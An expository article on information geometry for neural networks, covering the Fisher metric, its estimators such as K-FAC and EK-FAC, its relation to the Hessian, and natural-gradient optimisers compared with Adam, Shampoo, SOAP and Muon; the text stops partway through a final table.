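# What information geometry contributes to understanding neural network behaviour

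## What does the Fisher information metric measure?

Information geometry is the study of probability distributions as points in a curved space. The Fisher information metric gives a length to each small step in that space, and two distributions are close when data from one would be hard to tell from data from the other. *Half a century of information geometry, part 1* (Matsuzoe, 2023) traces the subject's origins in statistics to 1930, when Harold Hotelling pointed out in a short abstract that a family of distributions with adjustable parameters has the structure of a curved space. C. R. Rao published the idea independently in 1945. Nikolai Chentsov gave the metric a firm theoretical basis in work he collected in a 1972 Russian monograph, and from 1982 Shun-ichi Amari developed the geometry into a practical tool for statistics and, later, for training neural networks.

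Neural networks fit into this geometry because most of them output probabilities. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Changing a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer) changes those probabilities, and the Fisher metric measures by how much. Researchers use it to speed up training, trace behaviour back to training data, study the curvature of the loss, compare models and predict what an edit to the activations will do.

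### KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

The usual way to compare two distributions p and q over the same outcomes y is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q is how much more log-probability p gives an outcome than q does, averaged over outcomes drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 99% of the time is 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and in the opposite direction it is 0.64 nats. A network has a separate output distribution for each input, so comparing two networks involves averaging the divergence over a set of inputs.

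Suppose that someone moves the weights from θ to θ + d, where d is a small step. The KL divergence between the new outputs and the old ones is zero when d is zero and cannot go below zero, so it has no slope at that point, and the leading term is quadratic. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes it as

KL(new ‖ old) ≈ ½ dᵀF d

with an error of third order in d. Swapping the two distributions leaves the quadratic term as it is, so the asymmetry of KL divergence disappears for small steps. F is the Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix for short, and its definition is

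F = average of g gᵀ, where g = ∇ log p(y | x, θ)

The vector g is the gradient of the log-probability of output y given input x, so each entry gives the rate at which that log-probability changes as one weight increases. The outer product g gᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in g. F averages this table over inputs x and, for each input, over outputs y drawn from the model's own prediction. Since a step d in the weights changes the log-probability of y by about dᵀg, dᵀF d is about the average squared change in log-probability.

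The Fisher matrix depends heavily on where the inputs and outputs come from, and its names are used inconsistently. In machine learning, "Fisher" usually means the matrix with inputs from a dataset and outputs from the model, while "empirical Fisher" means the matrix with both inputs and labels from the dataset. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out that statisticians often call the first matrix the empirical Fisher and reserve "Fisher" for an average over the full distribution of inputs. For a large network, either matrix is far too big to store in full, so practitioners use approximations.

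### A coin in two sets of coordinates

A coin shows how all of this works with a single parameter. Let p be the probability of heads and let the parameter be the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which is the raw score that a network with a yes-or-no output computes before converting it to a probability. Raising the log-odds raises the log-probability of heads at the rate 1−p and lowers that of tails at the rate p. The average of the squares is

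F = p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

F is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.0099 for a coin with p = 0.99. A step of 0.1 in the log-odds therefore gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125 nats at the fair coin and about 0.00005 nats at the biased one, 25 times less. This divergence is the expected log-likelihood ratio per toss between the old coin and the new one, so the expected total reaches one nat after about 800 tosses for the fair coin and about 20,000 for the biased one.

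If p itself is the parameter, the same calculation gives F = 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at the fair coin and about 101 at the biased one, so the biased coin now has the larger value. A change of 0.1 in the log-odds is a change of 0.025 in p at the fair coin and only 0.00099 at the biased one. The changes in F and in step size cancel exactly, so F times the square of the step is the same for both parameters.

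| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| F with log-odds as the parameter | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Step in log-odds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F with p as the parameter | 4 | 101 |
| The same step in p | 0.025 | 0.00099 |
| KL divergence, in either coordinates | 0.00125 | 0.00005 |

Rewriting the parameters in new coordinates, called reparameterisation, can change the entries of the Fisher matrix F but not the length of a step. An individual entry or eigenvalue of F is therefore meaningful only when the coordinates are specified.

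The quadratic formula holds only for small steps. A step of 3 in the log-odds takes the fair coin to p = 0.95, and the formula predicts 1.125 nats where the true divergence is 0.50 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. For larger changes one can add up the lengths √(dᵀF d) of many small steps along a path. The length of the shortest such path is the Fisher-Rao distance, which is symmetric. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses its closed form for the next-token distributions p and q of language models:

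distance = 2 arccos Σ √( p(y) q(y) )

The numbers √p(y) are the coordinates of a point on a unit sphere, because their squares add up to one. The Fisher-Rao distance between two distributions is twice the angle between their points. With two possible outcomes, changing the probability of one from 0.98 to 0.99 covers about four times the distance of changing it from 0.50 to 0.51. For nearby distributions, the KL divergence is approximately half the square of this distance.

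### Chentsov's theorem

Other rules could give lengths to such steps. For example, one could treat the probabilities as coordinates and use Euclidean distance. The case for the Fisher metric rests on Chentsov's theorem, which starts from a single requirement.

Fujiwara (2022), in *Hommage to Chentsov's theorem*, illustrates the requirement by splitting each outcome of a two-outcome distribution (p₁, p₂) in fixed proportions, which gives four outcomes with probabilities λp₁, (1−λ)p₁, μp₂ and (1−μ)p₂. This is like tossing the coin and then tossing a second coin whose bias is already known. The second toss carries no information about the first coin, so it should not change how easy two candidate first coins are to tell apart, or the distance between them. Chentsov proved that, among metrics defined for every finite number of outcomes, only the Fisher metric and its constant multiples leave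 distances unchanged under every such split.

The Fisher metric passes this test. If the probability of outcome a changes by u(a), the squared length of the step is the sum of u(a)²/p(a). Splitting heads into two equal halves replaces u²/p with two terms, each equal to (u/2)²/(p/2), which add up to u²/p. By contrast, the contribution of heads to the squared Euclidean length would fall from u² to u²/2. Picozzi's sketch of the uniqueness proof uses similar reasoning. The metric must not depend on how the outcomes are labelled, which fixes its form at the uniform distribution. Splitting outcomes extends that form to every distribution with rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest.

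A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the original theorem applies to its next-token distributions without extension. The theorem requires every probability to be strictly positive, as *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes, because the formula divides by each of them. The softmax function turns a network's raw scores (its logits) into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so every probability is positive. The condition fails if a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens, because their probabilities become zero.

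The theorem fixes the metric only up to a constant. It concerns small steps, so it does not select KL divergence as the one correct measure of a large change. A network has a distribution for every input, and the theorem does not determine how much weight each input should get. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, observes that later versions for continuous data leave open the possibility of some other natural metric on an individual model, which is a restricted family of distributions. Dowty rules this out for exponential families, a class that includes the coin and the normal distribution, by also requiring that the metric scale in proportion to the number of independent samples.

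Two further limits matter more for neural networks. First, Chentsov's theorem singles out a metric only on probability distributions, not on weights or activations. Second, the metric doesn't depend on how outcomes are labelled, so it contains no information about what they mean. If a token's synonym and antonym start with equal probability, moving 1% of probability from the token to either one is a step of the same length.

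### From outputs back to weights and activations

The distance between two sets of weights has to be derived from the metric on the network's outputs, rather than from the weights as plain numbers, because many sets of numbers can describe the same network. In *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, Ollivier gives the example of a network whose units use the sigmoid function, a smooth step from 0 to 1. Replacing it with tanh, a similar step from −1 to 1, leaves the function that the network computes unchanged if one also divides the connection weights by 4 and shifts the biases. However, it changes the Euclidean distances between weights and the direction of the gradient. Ollivier therefore bases distance on "what the network does, rather than how it is represented as numbers".

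The construction is called a pullback. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how far each logit moves per unit change in each weight. A step d in the weights moves the logits by Jd. On the logits, the Fisher matrix of a softmax output is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities down its diagonal. The squared length of d is the squared length of the change in output that it causes, which gives

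F = average over inputs of Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

This is the same Fisher matrix as before, computed in a different order. The matrix for activations is computed the same way, but with derivatives taken with respect to the activation instead of the weights. *FishBack* (2026), a paper on steering language models (changing their activations while they run), stresses that the metric differs between an early layer and the final layer because of this Jacobian.

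A pullback metric can give a direction zero length. For example, if a coin's log-odds are the product of two weights, w₁w₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, a small step in the direction (2, −3) keeps the product at 6 to first order. The Fisher matrix is p(1−p) times the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), where p is the probability of heads, and multiplying it by (2, −3) gives zero. Strictly, this is not a metric, because a metric gives every nonzero step a positive length. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its geometry of activations on the same pullback and must separately require that no direction of interest has zero length. Models with such directions are called singular, and they need a separate theory.

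Directions of zero length are normal in large networks, partly because the rank of F is limited. Martens bounds it by the number of inputs times the rank of the output's own Fisher matrix. With 1,000 pictures and ten labels, the bound is 1,000 × 9 = 9,000, so a network with a million weights has at least 991,000 independent directions of zero length. Many of these have zero length only because F is computed from just those 1,000 pictures. A change of weights that doesn't affect the output on those pictures could still alter it on another, so zero length doesn't show that an edit is harmless.

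A large step can change the model's output even if its Fisher length is zero. In the two-weight coin, every entry of F is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, but moving both weights to 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 1.

Many methods need the inverse of F, which does not exist when some directions have zero length. The usual fix, called damping, is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to F. This makes the result depend on the coordinates again, because the added term measures changes in the numerical values of the weights. When Ollivier trained sigmoid and tanh versions of one network from the same starting point, their training paths began to separate after about a dozen iterations, though overall performance was the same.

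### How the Fisher matrix relates to the curvature of the loss

Training reduces a loss, which for classifiers and language models is normally the cross-entropy: minus the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label or token. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how the loss curves. Researchers often use the Fisher matrix in its place. For a softmax output the relation between the two is exact enough to write down, following Martens:

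Hessian = average of [ Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J + Σ (p_j − y_j) ∇²z_j ]

Here z_j is the logit for label j, ∇²z_j is its matrix of second derivatives, and y_j is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The term that contains J is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, the curvature that the loss would have if the logits were linear functions of the weights. It equals the Fisher matrix above at every setting of the weights, even when the network performs badly, because the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits does not depend on which label is correct. Labels from the data and labels from the model therefore give the same matrix. The identity requires treating the logits as the network's output and the softmax as part of the loss.

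The Hessian differs from the Fisher matrix by the remaining sum, which vanishes in a few cases. One is when the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression or the coin with its log-odds as the parameter. The logits of a network of ReLU units (which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero) are not linear in the weights. The network's output is piecewise linear in the input, but the weights of successive layers multiply one another, and a product such as w₁w₂ has a nonzero second derivative.

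The sum also averages to zero if the labels occur with the frequencies that the model predicts, because p_j − y_j then averages to zero for each input. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the Fisher matrix therefore approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one. For the two-weight coin at w₁ = w₂ = 0, both matrices are zero if the data contain as many heads as tails. If every toss came up heads, the Fisher matrix is still zero, because it does not depend on the labels, but the Hessian has eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves downward, which the Fisher matrix cannot show because its eigenvalues are never negative.

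When a network predicts every training label with near certainty, p_j − y_j is also small. But diag(p) − ppᵀ is then small as well, so the two matrices may agree only in that both are close to zero.

### When geometry says something about behaviour

A geometric measurement supports a claim about behaviour when it predicts changes in a model's output that it wasn't fitted to. The formula ½ dᵀF d can meet that standard because it gives a predicted KL divergence before anyone makes the change. Picozzi tested its counterpart for activations in 11 language models from six families, at three depths and on several prompts, by computing the predicted divergence for a small change and then making the change. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted scale. The models were small, between 125 million and 1.5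 billion parameters, and the changes were deliberately tiny. The result mostly confirms that a second-order expansion works as expected in real networks. It is harder to establish how well the prediction holds for changes of practical size.

A claim is relevant to safety if it bears on whether a model refuses dangerous requests, whether it is misaligned (acts on aims that its developers did not intend), whether it produces harmful output, or whether anyone can detect these things. Accurately predicting KL divergence is not enough to make a claim relevant in this sense. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.999, and an edit lowers this to 0.99. Harmful answers are now ten times as common. The KL divergence of the new distribution over refusing and complying from the old one is about 0.014 nats, the same as when a fair coin is altered to land heads 58.4% of the time.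 Someone has to decide which outcomes are harmful and measure those separately to learn that the first change matters and the second does not.

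## How is the Fisher matrix estimated in large networks?

The Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is too large to store in full for a large network. A single 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, an ordinary size in a language model, has 16.8 million weights. The block of the Fisher matrix that covers them has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up more than a million gigabytes at four bytes each.

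Researchers either store a simplified matrix or compute only products of F with particular vectors. They also have to choose which labels to use when computing gradients, and this choice alone can change the result a hundredfold.

### True and empirical Fisher

The true Fisher uses labels drawn from the model, and the empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data. For example, suppose a classifier has two labels, 0 and 1, and the correct label is always 1. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to label 1, and let the parameter be the log-odds of label 1. The true Fisher is p(1−p), as with the coin. The data contain only label 1, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 1−p, so the empirical Fisher is the square of this, (1−p)².

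| p | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

As training raises p, the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, from 0.5 to 0.99, the true Fisher falls about 25-fold and the empirical Fisher falls 2,500-fold. The curvature of the loss, which is p(1−p) in this example, also falls about 25-fold. The extra factor of about 100 comes from the classifier's shrinking error. A fall in the empirical Fisher can therefore reflect better fit more than flatter geometry. This matters for studies that use the empirical Fisher to measure how firmly a model refuses dangerous requests.

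The empirical Fisher can also be too large. If 10% of the labels were 0 and the classifier still had p = 0.99, the empirical Fisher would be 0.098, about ten times the true Fisher. The two are equal at p = 0.99 if exactly 1% of the labels are 0, because the predictions then match the label frequencies.

Kunstner, Hennig and Balles argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that large networks rarely meet the conditions under which the empirical Fisher matches the Hessian. The model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels and have enough data, relative to its capacity, to learn it. Networks that fit nearly every training example have individual gradients near zero, so their empirical Fisher is near zero even where the Hessian is not. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a match either. In a logistic regression example, the two matrices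 matched for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but differed for misspecified models with at least 85%.

One can estimate the true Fisher with the same number of gradient computations as the empirical Fisher by drawing a single label per input from the model's prediction and computing the gradient as if that label were correct. The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy. At p = 0.99, about 99 draws in 100 contribute 0.0001 and the remaining one contributes 0.98, so an estimate from 1,000 inputs is typically off by about a third. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used this method for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, feeding in real training text but drawing each "next token" from the model's distribution.

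### Diagonal and block-diagonal estimates

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of F, one number per weight, and ignores all interactions between weights. For the two-weight coin, this replaces the two 6s with zeros in the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). The squared length of the step (2, −3) becomes 72 p(1−p) instead of 0 under the full matrix, and that of the step (3, 2) becomes 97 p(1−p) instead of 169 p(1−p).

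Elastic weight consolidation, a method for training a network on several tasks in turn while preserving its performance on earlier ones, uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. It penalises the squared change in each weight in proportion to that weight's diagonal entry. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several ways to compute these entries on small photographs split into five tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without the penalty, 84.9% with an exact average over the model's labels, 83.8% with one sampled label per image and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is at best weak evidence of a real difference. An exact average over 500 images gave 84.6%, and training took less time than with the empirical Fisher on all the images.

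As a further shortcut, several popular software libraries square the combined gradient of a whole batch of examples, so gradients of opposite sign cancel before squaring. Van de Ven found that this version reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary empirical Fisher, but on a handwritten-digit task its best penalty strength was orders of magnitude larger than that of the exact version. A penalty strength copied from another paper may therefore be badly wrong if the two implementations compute "the Fisher" differently.

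A block-diagonal estimate keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer and sets those between layers to zero. It discards less than a diagonal estimate, but it makes the same errors on the two-weight coin if w₁ and w₂ are in successive layers. A block for one large weight matrix still has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, so it needs further compression.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, compresses a block by using the form of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is then sᵢaⱼ, and the Fisher entry for that weight and the one in row k and column l is the average of sᵢsₖaⱼaₗ. K-FAC replaces this average by a product of two averages:

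average of (sᵢsₖ aⱼaₗ) ≈ average of (sᵢsₖ) × average of (aⱼaₗ)

K-FAC now has to store only two matrices, A, the average of a aᵀ, and S, the average of s sᵀ. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, they contain 33.6 million numbers in total. The block becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, and its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer only has to invert the two small matrices.

The replacement discards any tendency for large activations and large gradients to occur on the same inputs. Suppose a layer has one weight, and a and s are both 1 on half the inputs and both 0 on the rest. The true entry is 0.5, but K-FAC gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If s is 1 exactly when a is 0, the true entry is 0 and K-FAC still gives 0.25. *LSVD* (2026), a paper on compressing vision-language models, derives a check for this error that takes little compute. The check divides the sum of the diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher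 by the same sum for K-FAC. A ratio above 1 means K-FAC underestimates the layer's total curvature, but the ratio cannot show whether K-FAC's curvature is right in individual directions.

A language model applies the same weights to every token, so its gradient is a sum over tokens. Grosse and colleagues point out that the Fisher entries grow in proportion to the number of tokens if the tokens' contributions are independent, and to its square if they are identical. For a 512-token text, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. The growth rate probably varies by direction in parameter space, since the topic of a text persists across many tokens and grammatical roles do not.

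EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, partly addresses this. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, the directions in which the approximate matrix only stretches or shrinks a vector, but changes how the eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching, are estimated. K-FAC takes each eigenvalue to be the product of one eigenvalue of A and one of S. EK-FAC instead projects actual gradients, summed over tokens, onto each eigenvector and uses the average square as the eigenvalue. This requires a third table, for a total of 50.3 million numbers in the 4,096-by-4,096 case. EK-FAC does not correct errors in K-FAC's eigenvectors.

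### Damping and random projection

Natural gradient training and influence functions both use the inverse of F, which divides by each eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalues therefore have the largest effect, and they are also the hardest to estimate. Damping replaces F with F + λI, so the inverse divides by e + λ instead of the eigenvalue e. With λ = 0.1, the factor for an eigenvalue of 1 falls from 1 to 0.91, and the factor for an eigenvalue of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 9.9. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer.

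Damping also determines how far one can compress F by random projection. This method multiplies every gradient by a random matrix with m rows and then works with an m-by-m version of F. The usual justification is that random projections roughly preserve distances between vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that this is not enough when a method inverts F. Without damping, m must be at least the rank of F, which in a large network is typically about the number of training examples. With damping, the required m depends on the effective dimension:

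effective dimension = Σ e / (e + λ), summed over the eigenvalues e of F

For example, suppose F has 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 4,990 of 0.001. Its rank is 5,000, but with λ = 0.1 its effective dimension is about 58. Hu and colleagues tested three small image classifiers and found that the error began to fall once m reached roughly the effective dimension.

Increasing the damping λ makes projection more accurate, but it does so by reducing the influence of F. An intermediate λ worked best for tracing predictions to training data, even though larger values gave smaller projection errors. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by performance on the task before choosing m.

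### Matrix-vector products

One can multiply F by a vector v without forming F, because Fv is the average of g(gᵀv) and gᵀv is a single number. This requires storing nothing larger than a gradient. Similarly, the squared length of a step d is the average of (gᵀd)². One therefore needs only enough inputs and sampled labels to predict the KL divergence that a given edit will cause, without the structural approximations above.

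The inverse is harder. A common method, LiSSA, starts from r = v and repeatedly replaces r by

v + r − α(F + λI)r

where α is a small step size. After enough repetitions, αr approaches (F + λI)⁻¹v. Each repetition costs at least as much as computing a gradient, it often takes thousands of them, and the whole procedure must start again for each new v. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J repetitions is roughly equivalent to extra damping of 1/(αJ). With α = 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions, this hidden damping is 0.1, which could easily exceed the λ that the researcher chose.

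Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They start from the EK-FAC answer and use EK-FAC to speed up convergence, so a few hundred iterations are enough. EK-FAC alone has a fixed error that more computation doesn't reduce.

### How large are the errors?

The most detailed measurements come from networks small enough for an exact calculation. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained networks with eight layers of 16 units on 8-by-8 images of digits. They multiplied a vector by each approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and measured how far the result was from the original vector. The table shows how much of K-FAC's extra error, compared with the exact Hessian, comes from each successive simplification.

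| Simplification | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Fisher matrix | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Fisher matrix to block-diagonal | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

Most of the error arises within layers, where K-FAC gets the eigenvalues wrong and both methods get some directions wrong. But after 10 passes, switching from the Hessian to the Fisher matrix contributed only 3.5% of the error and 72% of the loss in accuracy in tracing predictions to training data.

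It is unclear how far these figures carry over to language models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they traced the outputs of GPT-2-type models, though they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA in models of up to 810 million parameters, but that comparison doesn't rule out errors shared by both methods or a LiSSA run that stopped too early. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) tests the approximation more directly in vision transformers, by multiplying the same probe vectors by a K-FAC-style matrix and by the empirical Fisher and comparing the results. This avoids forming the large matrix, but a close match to the empirical Fisher would be only weak evidence of a close match to the true Fisher.

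### Which conclusions depend on the estimator?

Findings about the few directions of highest curvature depend least on which matrix is used. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compares the Hessian of a small transformer with the covariance of its gradients, which is closely related to the empirical Fisher. The top five directions of the two matrices overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 means that they span the same space. For directions ranked 180 to 200, the overlap was only about 0.1.

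Findings about low-curvature directions need more care. These directions matter, because when Wang and colleagues kept only the high-curvature ones, their estimates of how training examples affect predictions became clearly worse. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) computed K-FAC for a 7-billion-parameter language model using about 20 million tokens, then removed low-curvature parts of its weights. They ranked those parts by products of eigenvalues of A and S, which EK-FAC replaces. They measured the edit's effect on the model's output directly, so that result does not rely on K-FAC being accurate. However, the claim that the removed parts have low curvature depends on K-FAC's ranking, and EK-FAC might order them differently.

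Block-diagonal methods, including K-FAC and EK-FAC, set the entries of the Fisher matrix that link different layers to zero, so they cannot support any conclusion about how layers interact. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the share of error from dropping these entries rose from 6.6% in networks of depth one to 12.6% at depth eight, and large language models have dozens of layers. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the interactions between layers in models with billions of parameters, and says earlier estimators at that scale cannot capture them.

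## What does natural gradient reveal about learning?

A network learns by adjusting its weights in many small steps that lower the loss. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of distance, measured by how much the weights change. *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998) instead measures distance by how much the model's output distribution changes. Several current optimisers for language models are related to this idea, and reinforcement learning uses the same distance to limit how far training moves a model.

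### Steepest descent for a fixed KL divergence

Suppose a step d may change the outputs by ε nats of KL divergence. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss. For small steps, the loss changes by ∇Lᵀd and the KL divergence is ½ dᵀF d, so the problem is to make ∇Lᵀd as negative as possible while keeping ½ dᵀF d equal to ε. At the best d, the gradients of these two expressions point in opposite directions, so ∇L = −μF d for some positive number μ, and

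d = −(1/μ) F⁻¹∇L

The vector F⁻¹∇L is the natural gradient, and 1/μ acts as the learning rate. For example, suppose ∇L is (1, 0.1) and F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent moves the second weight a tenth as far as the first. The natural gradient is (1, 10), so it moves the second weight ten times as far as the first. The second weight gets the larger step because changing it has little effect on the outputs.

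With a single parameter, F affects only the size of the step. For example, if a model gives a coin a 0.99 probability of heads, but the training data contain as many heads as tails, the gradient of the loss in log-odds is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49. F is 0.0099, so the natural gradient is about 49.5. The log-odds start at 4.6 and should fall to 0, but a full step takes them to −44.9. The model then treats heads as almost impossible, and the loss rises from 2.3 nats to about 22.

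The overshoot happens because F describes the coin only near p = 0.99, where the outputs barely respond to the log-odds. Damping with λ = 0.1 reduces the step to 0.49/0.1099 = 4.46, which takes p to 0.53. With λ = 0.01 the step is 24.6 and still overshoots badly. A smaller learning rate would also prevent the overshoot, but Martens points out that it shrinks the step by the same factor in every direction, including those where the step was already sensible. Damping mostly shrinks the step in directions where F is small.

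### What invariance does and does not promise

The usual argument for natural gradient is that it does not depend on the coordinates in which the weights are written. In the coin example, this holds closely for small steps but fails for large ones. With p itself as the parameter, the gradient is 49.5 and F is 101, so the natural gradient is 0.49. A full step takes p from 0.99 to exactly 0.5, whereas the full step in log-odds ended near zero. If both steps are a thousand times smaller, both take p to 0.9895.

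Natural gradient follows the same path in every coordinate system only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Martens proves that finite steps also agree when the new coordinates are a linear function of the old ones plus a constant. For other coordinate changes, the disagreement depends on the step size and on how sharply the new coordinates bend relative to the old ones.

The same proof means that the empirical Fisher also transforms correctly between coordinates, so invariance alone can't show that the true Fisher is the right matrix to use.

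Approximations to the natural gradient lose more of the invariance. Ollivier describes a version that keeps a separate block of F for the weights entering each unit and ignores interactions between units. With a diagonal matrix, rotating the coordinates changes the steps. If the optimiser takes the square root of the matrix, as several popular ones do, even rescaling a weight changes the steps. If a weight θ is written as 10γ, the gradient for γ is 10 times as large and its Fisher entry is 100 times as large. Dividing by the full entry gives the same change in θ as before, but dividing by its square root gives a change 10 times as large.

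### How Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon differ from natural gradient

Adam has long been the default for training language models, usually in a variant called AdamW that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. The table gives their updates for a layer with gradient matrix G, leaving out momentum (averaging recent gradients) and the learning rate. A and S are the two small matrices that K-FAC stores.

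| Optimiser | Update |
|---|---|
| Natural gradient with K-FAC | S⁻¹ G A⁻¹ |
| Adam | each entry of G divided by the square root of its average square |
| Shampoo | L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4), where L averages GGᵀ and R averages GᵀG |
| SOAP | Adam's update, computed in the eigenvectors of L and R |
| Muon | UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition |

The four practical optimisers use gradients computed from the labels in the data, usually combined over a batch, so at best they approximate the empirical Fisher.

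Adam's square root is a larger departure from natural gradient. Martens uses the example of the loss ½θ², for which the true Fisher is 1 and the empirical Fisher is θ². At θ = 0.1, the natural gradient is 0.1, and a full step reaches the minimum. Dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher instead gives a step of 10. Dividing it by the square root of the empirical Fisher gives a step of 1 however close θ is to zero, so the optimiser can converge only if the learning rate shrinks. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* concludes that the square root avoids very large steps but takes Adam further from natural gradient.

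Shampoo has a closer mathematical link to curvature. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (Morwani, Shapira and Vyas, 2024) shows that the square of Shampoo's preconditioning matrix is close to the best Kronecker product approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix, or of the covariance of the gradients. Shampoo uses the unsquared matrix. *Towards Efficient Optimizer Design for LLM via Structured Fisher Approximation* (2025) accordingly derives Shampoo as a square-root version of natural gradient. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) describes the choice between the squared and unsquared matrix as still debated.

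Taking the square root has a large effect. Suppose G has singular values 10 and 0.1, and Shampoo computes L and R from G alone. Both singular values of its update are then 1, the same as in Muon's update. Without the square root, they would be 0.1 and 10, so the direction with the smaller singular value in G would get the larger update.

If these optimisers do not closely approximate natural gradient, something else must explain why they work. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation* suggests that dividing by squared gradients reduces steps in directions where the gradient is noisy. Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, found evidence for this in a 162-million-parameter language model, tuning each optimiser separately. Muon reached Adam's final loss in 80–83% of the steps, and a version of Muon that also adapts to the size of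 recent updates in each weight took 74–77%. SOAP took 66–68%, even though Muon came much closer to making all singular values equal. That version of SOAP took about three times as long per step as Adam, so it did not save time overall.

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) replaced the singular values in Muon's update with random noise. The resulting optimiser kept the gradient's singular vectors and still prevented the largest singular values from dominating. It closely matched Muon on GPT-2-scale models. Removing only the largest 5% or so of singular values from ordinary gradient descent's updates helped but did not match Muon. The experiment counts against explanations that need a precise geometry. However, it tested the geometry usually proposed for Muon, which is based on the largest singular value, and not the Fisher metric.

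### Evidence from training language models

Amari proved that natural gradient, when learning from a stream of examples, eventually becomes as accurate as the best possible estimate from all the data at once. However, Martens shows that plain gradient descent can reach a similar long-run rate if one averages the weights over many steps. Theory suggests that using curvature helps mainly to remove the error left over from the starting point, which matters most when large batches keep gradient noise low.

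In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of 45 and 150 million parameters with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for a language model's softmax output. To avoid storing the matrix, they replaced the network with its linear approximation at the current weights, replaced the loss with a quadratic, and used Muon to minimise the result. They then searched along the proposed direction to choose the step length.

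| Method | Steps to reach a loss of 3.25 | Batch size in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million |
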